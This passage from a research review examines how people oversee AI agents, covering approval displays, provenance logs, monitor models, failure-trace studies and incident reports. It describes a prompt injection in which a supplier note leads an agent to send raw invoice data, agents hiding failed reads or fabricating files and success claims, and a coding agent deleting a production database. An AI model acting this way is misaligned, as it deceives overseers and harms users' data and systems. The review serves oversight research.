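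Plans are hard to check partly because they leave out much of the information behind them. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents at work or in their studies. One described a plan that was impossible to carry out because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer can't catch such problems by comparing the plan with the original request, because the two match.

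Felder and colleagues then built a display that lists a plan's assumptions and lets developers challenge them one at a time. The 16 developers who tried it reported more control over the agent's work but took longer to review its plans. The comparison did not measure how many planted errors the developers caught, so it can't show whether listing assumptions helps people find false ones.

Checking at intermediate steps may at least limit how far an error spreads. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work partway through reduced the time to complete a task by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it to checking only at the end.

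### Approving an action that depends on earlier ones

An action that looks harmless on its own can break a rule because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

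Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval displays, 20 per display. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step workflows.

| Display | What it showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
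|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The details of the action, such as the file and recipient | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's restriction and every earlier step in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked provenance | The same facts as the log, with the relevant earlier steps connected to the action | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

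In the invoice example, the linked provenance display quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the approval buttons, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the two steps behind that statement. The display leaves out whether the action breaks the restriction, because including this would have given its users a fact that people with the log did not have.

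Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The share of violations that people approved fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points when the display connected the facts in the log. Approval of legitimate requests fell by only about 6 points from the first display to the last, so people were not simply rejecting more of everything.

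The advantage of linked provenance over the log is uncertain. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between people and between scenarios, the difference was −7.9 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Linking the evidence could therefore have prevented a large share of the remaining mistakes or made people slightly more likely to approve a violation. There is better evidence that it saved time, about five seconds per decision.

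### Violations visible in the action or only in its history

Hossain and colleagues distinguished local violations from cumulative ones. A reviewer can spot a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from the action itself, but has to connect the action with earlier steps to spot a cumulative one, such as sending the invoice file.

| Violations approved | Chronological log | Linked provenance |
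|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 (25%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 (36%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |

Of the experiments on agents, this one comes closest to comparing late errors with early ones. The same people judged both kinds of violation on the same display and had the same decision to make. With either display, they approved more of the violations that they could recognise only from earlier steps.

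Across the displays, participants approved 17 of 80 local violations (21 per cent) and 51 of 160 cumulative ones (32 per cent). If every decision is treated as independent, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 22 percentage points. The true uncertainty is greater, because only 40 people made these decisions and the same scenarios came up repeatedly. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not preregister it, meaning they had not publicly committed to it before collecting the data.

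Local and cumulative violations may also have differed in other ways. The two groups do not overlap, but both overlap with groups that Hossain and colleagues defined by other features, such as whether the workflow had 12 steps. If cumulative violations came up more often in long workflows, people may have missed them because there was more to read.

The comparison also doesn't separate early-stage errors from late-stage ones. An earlier step can be a wrong action based on accurate information. In the invoice example, a malicious note corrupted the agent's information, and the agent then took a wrong action by copying data it should have left alone. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, might also have begun with bad information, because the attackers in this study could influence the agent only through content it read, like an email or a document.

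Linked provenance reduced approvals by about 9 percentage points for cumulative violations and 8 for local ones. If people mainly had trouble connecting the steps, it should have helped noticeably more with cumulative violations. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each display. These numbers are too small to rule out an advantage for linked provenance, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to explain a long chain.

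This breakdown covers only the two displays that included the agent's earlier steps. The gap would probably be wider with a plain prompt, which contains no evidence of a cumulative violation.

### What a linked provenance display depends on

A statement about where a file came from is useful only if it is correct, so the system designed by Hossain and colleagues uses a separate recorder, rather than the agent's own account, to log each tool call and its effects. When the agent writes a file, the system links that file to everything the agent read to produce it. This can link a file to sources that contributed nothing, but it avoids silently losing track of a sensitive source.

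In a test without human reviewers, the software flagged 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, so it also did worse when the evidence was spread across several steps. It flagged only 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the links between files and their sources, and 51 when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete.

The researchers also let the software block any action that it flagged or couldn't assess. Without blocking, two agents built on small open models carried out violations in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. With blocking, these figures fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Software can therefore stop some violations without human review, so people could concentrate on the cases it can't settle. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether related software can find important choices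 that an agent did not report and point the user to the evidence.

All the statements in the approval experiment were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause automation bias, and they recommend testing whether reviewers would notice one. There is reason for concern, since people who used the checklist display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

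For the hotel booking, linked provenance would show that the Park's $109.25 came from a particular price list plus 15 per cent tax. The organiser could open that list without searching the trace, and would see last year's date if the page had one. The display would not show that an undated list was old, or that the Canal was missing.

### Defects in finished code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check finished work. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.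 The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

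Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened to each defect:

| Step | Defects reaching it | Share of those at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer looked beyond the required check | 65 of 71 | 92% |
| Programmer produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 of 65 | 54% |
| Programmer recognised the defect | 30 of 35 | 86% |
| Programmer fixed it | 26 of 30 | 87% |

The programmers fixed the other two defects without going through all of these steps. The first three rows correspond to the three probabilities used earlier to calculate the chance of catching an error. Programmers nearly always checked something, but the largest drop came at the next step, because they often reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to check its own code.

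In one task, the agent had to calculate customers' balances but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In the process-control experiment, most students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings but failed to take them in. The students knew which readings to check, while the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong.

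Nine of the 12 programmers who had the refund defect fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. The agent had adequate instructions when it wrote the code containing each error, yet the fix rates differed by 67 percentage points, compared with only about 11 points between local and cumulative violations in the approval experiment. The difficulty of spotting a particular error can therefore easily outweigh any general effect of the stage at which it occurs.

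A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a task with correct code came in between. The evidence for this effect is weak. The second figure comes from only six people, the p-value for the difference was 0.046, and programmers fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

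If the effect is real, it faded much faster than in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where students who had seen the aid fail early kept checking slightly more than the others throughout the session. The programmers did improve, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of their session and 51 per cent in the second. The improvement may have come from seeing the results of their earlier work or from having more practice.

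### Visibility as an alternative explanation

The programming experiment varied how visible an error was and kept its stage the same. With both silent defects and visible failures, the agent had adequate requirements and wrote faulty code, which is a late-stage error. The programmers readily recognised the problem when a failed check and a comment pointed it out, but left 61 per cent of the silent defects in place. (The visible failures were also cruder, such as returning no result, so the comment may not account for the whole difference.)

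Another possible explanation, then, is that people miss errors in information gathering because the evidence against them is often harder to reach. If so, the stage at which an error occurs has no effect of its own.

The two explanations predict different things about the hotel booking. Suppose the approval screen labels the Park's price "last year's rate" and also shows that the booking is for the wrong week. If visibility is what matters, the organiser should notice the old price about as often as the wrong week. If the stage itself matters, the organiser should miss the old price more often than the wrong week, even though both are on the same screen.

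The difference also affects where designers should put checks. If early errors are harder to catch because they happen early, overseers should spend extra effort on the agent's sources. If they are harder to catch because overseers can't see them, overseers should check whatever is hidden, including late steps such as the dates the agent actually submitted.

Either the stage of the error or its visibility could explain the result of the approval experiment, because cumulative violations involved earlier steps and were also less visible. The silent defects in the programming experiment show that a late-stage error can be hard to catch when nothing draws attention to it. But that experiment had no early-stage errors for comparison, so it doesn't rule out an effect of stage.

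People don't always stop errors that they can see. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the tasks the user had set, and the approval screen described each one plainly. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of these actions (96 of 238). Approval ranged from 21 per cent for a public post saying the user was travelling to 88 per cent for a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

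Some of these people may have been happy for the assistant to make the decision, so 40 per cent is not the share of errors they missed. But 35 per cent also let the assistant read private messages it did not need, and the same share let it permanently delete an old timesheet. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved about a fifth of the local violations. They could see what the agent was going to do, but they too may not have compared it carefully with what they had asked for.

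### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent can also change where an overseer looks, and therefore what they see. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item added to the shopping basket. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

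People avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when acting alone on ten of the websites, equally often on four and less often on two. For example, avoidance of the pre-ticked box rose from 33 per cent alone to 80 per cent when overseeing, while avoidance of an unnecessary account registration fell from 40 to 25 per cent. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the results for single websites are very uncertain.

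Part of this result is due to the agent itself. In earlier tests without an overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, participants avoided the manipulation 54 per cent of the time on average when overseeing the agent, compared with 33 per cent when working alone.

People often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They stopped the task because the agent did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping whenever something looks odd can prevent harm from an unidentified error, whether the error is in gathering information or in choosing an action. But it leaves the task unfinished, and it doesn't help when the agent's behavior looks normal, as it would if the agent read an undated price list.

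Participants also noticed manipulative design slightly less often when they were watching the agent. They reported seeing none in 66 per cent of the tasks they oversaw and 59 per cent of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected or the browser tab it had opened. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags but later returned to the website and decided they might be too small.

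Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. It resembles the effect in the target-cueing experiments, where correct cues drew people's attention away from unexpected targets. The website gave participants independent evidence about the other products, but they did not look at it. An organiser who watches the agent compare the Park with the Station could overlook the Canal in the same way, even if it appeared further down the page.

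The display added to the problem by dividing people's attention between the agent's written plan and its actions in the browser. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The participants were watching recordings, so they couldn't take over and correct a single step as they could with a live agent. They may have abandoned more tasks for this reason.

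## Where errors enter in recorded agent runs and reported incidents

In the oversight experiments, researchers usually chose which errors people would face, whereas recorded runs show which errors agents make on their own and how long they take to surface. In two studies of failed runs, the error that caused the failure usually came early and had no visible effect for several steps. But neither study involved human overseers, and neither shows clearly whether bad information or bad choices cause more failures.

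### Tracing a failure to its origin

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the whole run as their unit of study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They examined 95 failures of systems in which several agents work together. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at question-answering tasks, and the other seven from a second collection.

The origin of a failure is the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. The symptom is the step where an agent gave the wrong output as final, or where the run ended. Contradicting evidence is any observation or message before the symptom that conflicted with the mistaken belief or action.

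Suppose the hotel agent reads last year's price list at step 4, overlooks the current rate on a booking page at step 9, and recommends the Park at step 12. The error's origin is step 4 and its symptom is step 12, a distance of eight steps. The booking page is contradicting evidence. If the agent had never opened it, the run might have contained none.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the runs. It read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, one of which classified the error's origin. A wrong choice made with adequate information counted as a decision. A fabrication was an assertion of something the agent had not observed, and an integration error was misreading or dropping an observation that was in the agent's input.

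### Bad choices and bad information

These kinds correspond only roughly to the four stages of automation:

| Kind of origin | Runs | Closest stage | Why the match is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 40 (42%) | Decision selection | Choosing search terms or stopping a search too soon belongs to information acquisition |
| Fabrication | 25 (26%) | Information acquisition or analysis | Some agents passed an invented file path or other placeholder to a tool, which can be an implementation error |
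| Misread or dropped observation | 10 (11%) | Information analysis | Dropping an observation can also be a filtering error in acquisition |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 (8%) | Unclear | A garbled task is a wrong action by the sender and bad information for the receiver |
| Faulty tool or interface | 7 (7%) | Acquisition or implementation | It depends on whether the agent was using the tool to read or to act |
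| Defective instructions | 4 (4%) | None | The error came before the agents started |
| External system | 1 (1%) | Unclear | It depends on what the agent was using the system for |

The study can't show whether early-stage or late-stage errors are more common. On the simplest reading, 40 failures began at a late stage, 35 began at an early stage and 20 fit neither category. But if just three of the 40 wrong decisions were about what to search for or when to stop, they would count as early-stage errors, which would then outnumber late ones.

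In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first corrupted what the agents knew or planned, such as a list of facts or a belief about a web page. A poor early choice can therefore leave later steps relying on false information, much as a bad source can.

Fabrications need a different check from the one that would catch an old price list, because an invented price has no source to open. Wang and colleagues judged provenance the most direct safeguard in 20 runs, most of them fabrications, because a system that refused to store any fact without a source would have rejected them. The same rule would have accepted last year's $95, because the old price list was its source.

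### How far the errors travelled

In the Who&When runs, the error began a median of 18% of the way through, and its symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or about two thirds of the run. The median gap was 6 steps for 35 wrong decisions, 5 for 25 fabrications and 8.5 for 10 misread or dropped observations. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents tend to accept and report a made-up fact within a few turns but carry a misread observation further before it surfaces.

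Ten runs are too few to establish that, and the comparison mixes two very different systems. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts, had a median run of 9 steps. Magentic-One, in which one agent coordinates a web browser, a programmer and others, had a median of 33. The published percentages imply that 23 of the 25 fabrications came from CaptainAgent, so the distance may be shorter for fabrications because CaptainAgent's runs were shorter.

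The symptom is the point at which the wrong answer appears, and the user may accept that answer, so distance to the symptom also doesn't measure how long a person would take to notice the error. A short distance can even make oversight harder, because it leaves fewer steps in which to intervene.

Some runs ended in ways that had little to do with the original error. In 55 per cent of the Magentic-One runs, the surrounding software supplied a final answer that no agent had produced. A scan of the full collection traced this to the model provider's content filter, which had blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 21 of the 25 runs in the collection that ended this way, the people who labelled the failures blamed an agent other than the coordinating one. They may have been right about an earlier mistake, but their labels could not show that the answer came from outside the agents.

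### Evidence that no agent used

Evidence contradicting the error was present in 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), and in 32 of these it was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 60 (88 per cent), it reached an agent but had no effect. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

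A person reading the traces could therefore have found contradicting evidence in most of these failures. In the other 27 runs, they would have needed outside knowledge or another source. The most useful figure for comparing early and late errors would be the share of each with such evidence in the trace, but the main results give that share by system instead, at 90 per cent for Magentic-One and 64 per cent for CaptainAgent.

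The sample also understates how well agents correct themselves, because it contains only failed runs and counts an error as the origin only if its consequences lasted to the end. In 34 runs, the agents responded to a problem but never fully removed the error. If they had removed it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

Wang and colleagues did not have humans check Claude's labels. For the 88 Who&When runs, they compared the step where Claude placed the origin of the error with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. The two coincided in 40 runs, and Claude's step came earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some disagreement is natural, because the labellers were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which need not be the first error. But the comparison tests only the timing of errors, while any mapping to the four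 stages depends on the labels for the kind of error. Wang and colleagues expect that human checking would change some of those labels.

No person supervised these runs, and in 92 of them the agent took no action on a shared or outside system. The runs include almost no irreversible actions, such as a non-refundable booking, so they can't be used to test the argument from irreversibility.

### Coding agents and delayed warnings

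*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more human checking, also found that errors come early. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels. The agents ran on seven models that are now well behind the best, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

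The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the agent was past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery in each run and found a median of one step, so recovery was often possible only briefly.

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a particular repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent misread the lack of an error as success, so it wrote the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to record its work in the repository. Until then, anyone watching would have seen about 20 steps of apparently normal work.

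Zhao and colleagues also classified the causes:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked necessary knowledge | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable strategy but executed it badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
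| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

They call 58 per cent of the errors "epistemic", meaning that the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. This category overlaps with the wrong decisions to which Wang and colleagues attribute 42 per cent of failures, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. For example, an agent that forgets a stated requirement and picks the wrong itinerary has made an epistemic error, but Wang and colleagues could count it as a wrong decision because the agent had adequate information.

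Under a narrower count that includes only unverified assumptions, misread output and ignored evidence, early-stage errors account for 39 per cent of the failed coding runs. In the other study, 37 per cent of failures began with a fabrication or a misread or dropped observation. The figures are close, but this means little because the definitions differ so much.

The two studies found fabrication at different points. In 26 per cent of the coding agents' failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with made-up evidence, and 84 per cent of this fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. The study's list of causes had no separate entry for fabrication, so it could have missed cases in which fabrication led to the failure. But late fabrication is also a problem for oversight, because it can hide an earlier error just when the error's effects might otherwise show.

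Zhao and colleagues also studied 610 successful runs, which the 95-run study could not do. In 71 per cent of them, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74 per cent) and failed runs (72 per cent). But agents in successful runs were more likely to react to at least one signal while recovery was still possible (92 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in failed runs). An early error is therefore often harmless if the agent reacts to evidence of it.

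### Which errors a software monitor could spot

Zhao and colleagues tested whether another model could recognise a failure while it was happening. The monitor read 2,659 excerpts from 600 runs, half of them successful. Each excerpt covered only the opening part of a run, and the monitor judged whether the agent could still recover. Its alarms were right 82 per cent of the time, but it missed most of the cases it should have flagged. It caught 18 per cent when given only the task's name and 29 per cent when also given the main requirements.

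| Type of error | Caught with the task name only | Caught with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Unverified assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

The monitor could spot errors caused by obstacles from the agent's behavior alone, so seeing the requirements helped little. To catch the other errors, it needed something to compare the behavior with. With the requirements, it caught unverified assumptions about as often as gaps in capability, which suggests that a false belief is not always harder to spot than a lack of skill.

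This weakly favors visibility over stage as the explanation. A gap in capability can affect any of the four stages, so it isn't the same as a late-stage error. In addition, the monitor was a language model, which may notice different things than people do.

### Agents that hide failed reads and downloads

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how often agents cover up a failed read or download. They gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked. GPT-5 then judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

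They describe concealment with a function Φ that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent deceives its user when

Φ(final report) > Φ(actual run)

The report makes a failed run look like a success. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and a guess counts as honest if the agent says it is guessing.

| Problem | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 63% |
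| The file lacked the information | Answered without saying so | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 54% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72% |
| | Made up the file | 22% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report this | 61% |
| | Made up the file | 45% |

The rate of concealment varied widely between models. With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 concealed the failure in 27.5 per cent of tasks and Kimi K2 in 97.5 per cent. GPT-5 always disclosed that a file did not exist online, but when it had no tool for downloading files, it did not report the failure in 72.5 per cent of cases. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

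Many of the reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, concealment fell by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems also reduced concealment, but the rates were still 25 to 50 per cent. A hotel template with a compulsory price field may therefore encourage an agent to guess the price.

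These errors are often visible in the trace, though not in the final report. In one run, the agent's log contained "Dose found: None" shortly before the agent gave a definite dose. An overseer could see that problem from the log alone, but would need an outside source to find a problem with an undated price list. A made-up file is harder to spot because the agent may save it under the requested name, then open and cite it like any other document. The overseer would have to notice that the agent wrote the file itself.

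Guo and colleagues did not test people, and almost all of the obstacles they created affected access to information. Their results show that agents may hide failed reads and downloads, but do not establish whether agents are less likely to hide failed bookings or payments.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the 95-run study, sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 152 incidents (22 per cent), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

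In 114 of the 152 cases, the user was involved in each of the system's contributions, and the error was usually in a finished output that looked correct. In the other 38, the agent worked with more autonomy and could carry the error unseen into later steps.

Reported incidents include errors in both information gathering and choice of action. The consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. These errors were in the information, and an academic outside the firm found them after publication. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. That looks like an error in choice of action,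 unless the agent had misunderstood what the check was for.

In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved agents with high autonomy. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Closer attention would not have helped once the deletion started, which illustrates the argument from irreversibility. But missing information may also have played a part, because the agent was using an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, and nothing made it obvious that the token also allowed deletion.

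### Errors that never become incidents

An error reaches a public database only if someone notices it, traces it to the agent and reports it. The organiser will find out about a booking for the wrong week, but may never learn of the overpayment at the Park.

Incident databases will overrepresent whichever type of error people discover more often. Suppose agents make 1,000 early errors and 1,000 late ones, all of which escape the overseer and cause harm. If people later discover 10 per cent of the early errors and 80 per cent of the late ones, and 5 per cent of the discovered errors become public, the database would contain 5 early errors and 40 late ones. These percentages are invented for illustration.

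Like the aircraft accident records, these databases leave out most errors that an overseer caught in time, so nobody can use them to calculate the chance of catching an error. Wang, Zhu and colleagues likewise say that their own counts describe the documented record, not how often each failure happens. For example, undetected errors account for 25 per cent of the low-autonomy incidents and 16 per cent of the high-autonomy ones, but this difference does not show that errors are easier to notice when agents have more autonomy.

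Even the "undetected" incidents were eventually detected. The invented references in the Deloitte report came to light because a knowledgeable reader could look for the works and fail to find them. If the report had instead cited real sources for outdated figures, the error might have gone unnoticed.

Benchmark runs have less of this problem, because researchers know the right answer in advance and can count failures that a user would never have noticed. But unlike reported incidents, they involve no real users or consequences. The two incident databases would be more useful if they also recorded how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, and whether the agent had to pass a checkpoint.

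### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people oversee Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in ordinary use. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions.

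Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Some people therefore intervene while an agent is working from incomplete information, at least when they have information it lacks. The data don't record how often users fail to intervene, because an error they miss produces no interruption. Claude classified the reasons, and some of the corrections may have concerned bad choices of action.

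Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of action requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. People seem to engage more with a plan, where a misunderstanding of the task may be visible, than with a single command. These figures don't measure how often users catch errors, since most commands were probably harmless and people may reject a plan because they prefer another. But users may have approved some dangerous commands, since paid testers in Anthropic's own experiment stopped only 14 per cent of those they saw.

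In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most approval requests with an automatic check by default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and it screens incoming material for hidden instructions. It could stop an agent from deleting a database or obeying a malicious web page, but it isn't designed to detect that a genuine price list is a year old.

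Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. The users in its data can therefore probably notice errors more easily than someone who has asked an agent to research a question they can't answer themselves.

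## Which human-factors findings carry over to generative agents

The people in the older experiments had learned a particular task before a machine took over part of it. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that researchers therefore lack a sound basis for predicting how generative AI will affect the nearly one billion people who use it. Automation bias is the finding most likely to carry over. Reduced monitoring and loss of skill probably carry over too, but the evidence for them is weaker. The experiments on agents have not properly tested whether automating the choice of action is especially harmful.

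### The conditions behind the older findings

Pak and colleagues apply the four-stage model to generative AI and conclude that the AI automates all four stages at once. Its users have no training and can ask for help with anything, whereas effects such as the lumberjack effect were found in trained operators doing tasks with known limits. Pak and colleagues leave open whether these effects persist, grow stronger or take a different form when all these conditions change together.

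The lumberjack effect may well take a different form with generative agents. It includes a decline in how well people do a task by hand after the automation stops. An organiser who has never booked rooms for a group has no such skill to lose, so their problem would be never having learned what to look for.

The older studies differ less from the use of generative agents than it may seem. The operators described as trained included Skitka's novices and process-control students with a few hours of training. Complete automation isn't entirely new either, since the most automated process-control aid handled everything from diagnosis to repair. But those students knew what a normal reading looked like and where to find it, while someone who asks an agent about an unfamiliar subject may know neither.

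*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) goes further and argues that the four-stage model predicts the greatest burden on supervisors when every stage is highly automated. That prediction requires the lumberjack effect to hold for agents, which Pak and colleagues consider unsettled.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the remaining human work harder. She observed that designers who wanted to remove unreliable operators from industrial plants still left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators had to monitor the machine and take over when it failed, and both jobs required skills that people learn by running the plant themselves.

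An experienced operator who only monitors will gradually lose the fine control needed to steady a process by hand. Knowledge also fades without use, and Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Even a skilled operator needs time to learn the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

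Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The process-control students who opened the right readings but could not report them had the same difficulty.

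Bainbridge's most important point for AI agents is that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator can't check whether each decision is correct, only whether it seems acceptable. She calls monitoring such decisions an "impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond recovery, so she recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". An agent that fills a gap in its table with a plausible price hides its failure.

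Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on plant experience and a small number of studies, and some of it applies to agents better than the rest. The loss of fast manual control matters less than in a plant, because an organiser rarely has to take over a hotel booking within seconds. Monitoring is a bigger problem, because the organiser may have no alarm or control panel.

### From writing to checking

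Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, find similar problems in studies of people, mainly programmers, using generative AI. Their main concern is lost productivity. They argue that these tools turn people from producers into evaluators, who know less about the work because they didn't do it. In one experiment they describe, programmers using the coding assistant Copilot more often failed to finish their tasks than those using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish.

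Participants in these studies said they found errors harder to locate in code they had not written. When Copilot offered many suggestions, some people scanned them for familiar keywords instead of reading them closely. Simkute and colleagues also describe how suggestions interrupt people's work and separate information from its context. For example, a programmer who finds an answer on a website also sees the discussion around it, but an AI tool may give the same answer without that discussion.

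Much of this evidence comes from small studies of early coding assistants, which completed a few lines at a time. It shows that checking can be hard work, but it is less informative about how many errors people miss. Newer agents give people even less reason to follow the work. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said that "you do not think" when handing a whole task to an agent that revises its own work, in contrast to copying code back and forth.

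### Where agents differ most from older automation

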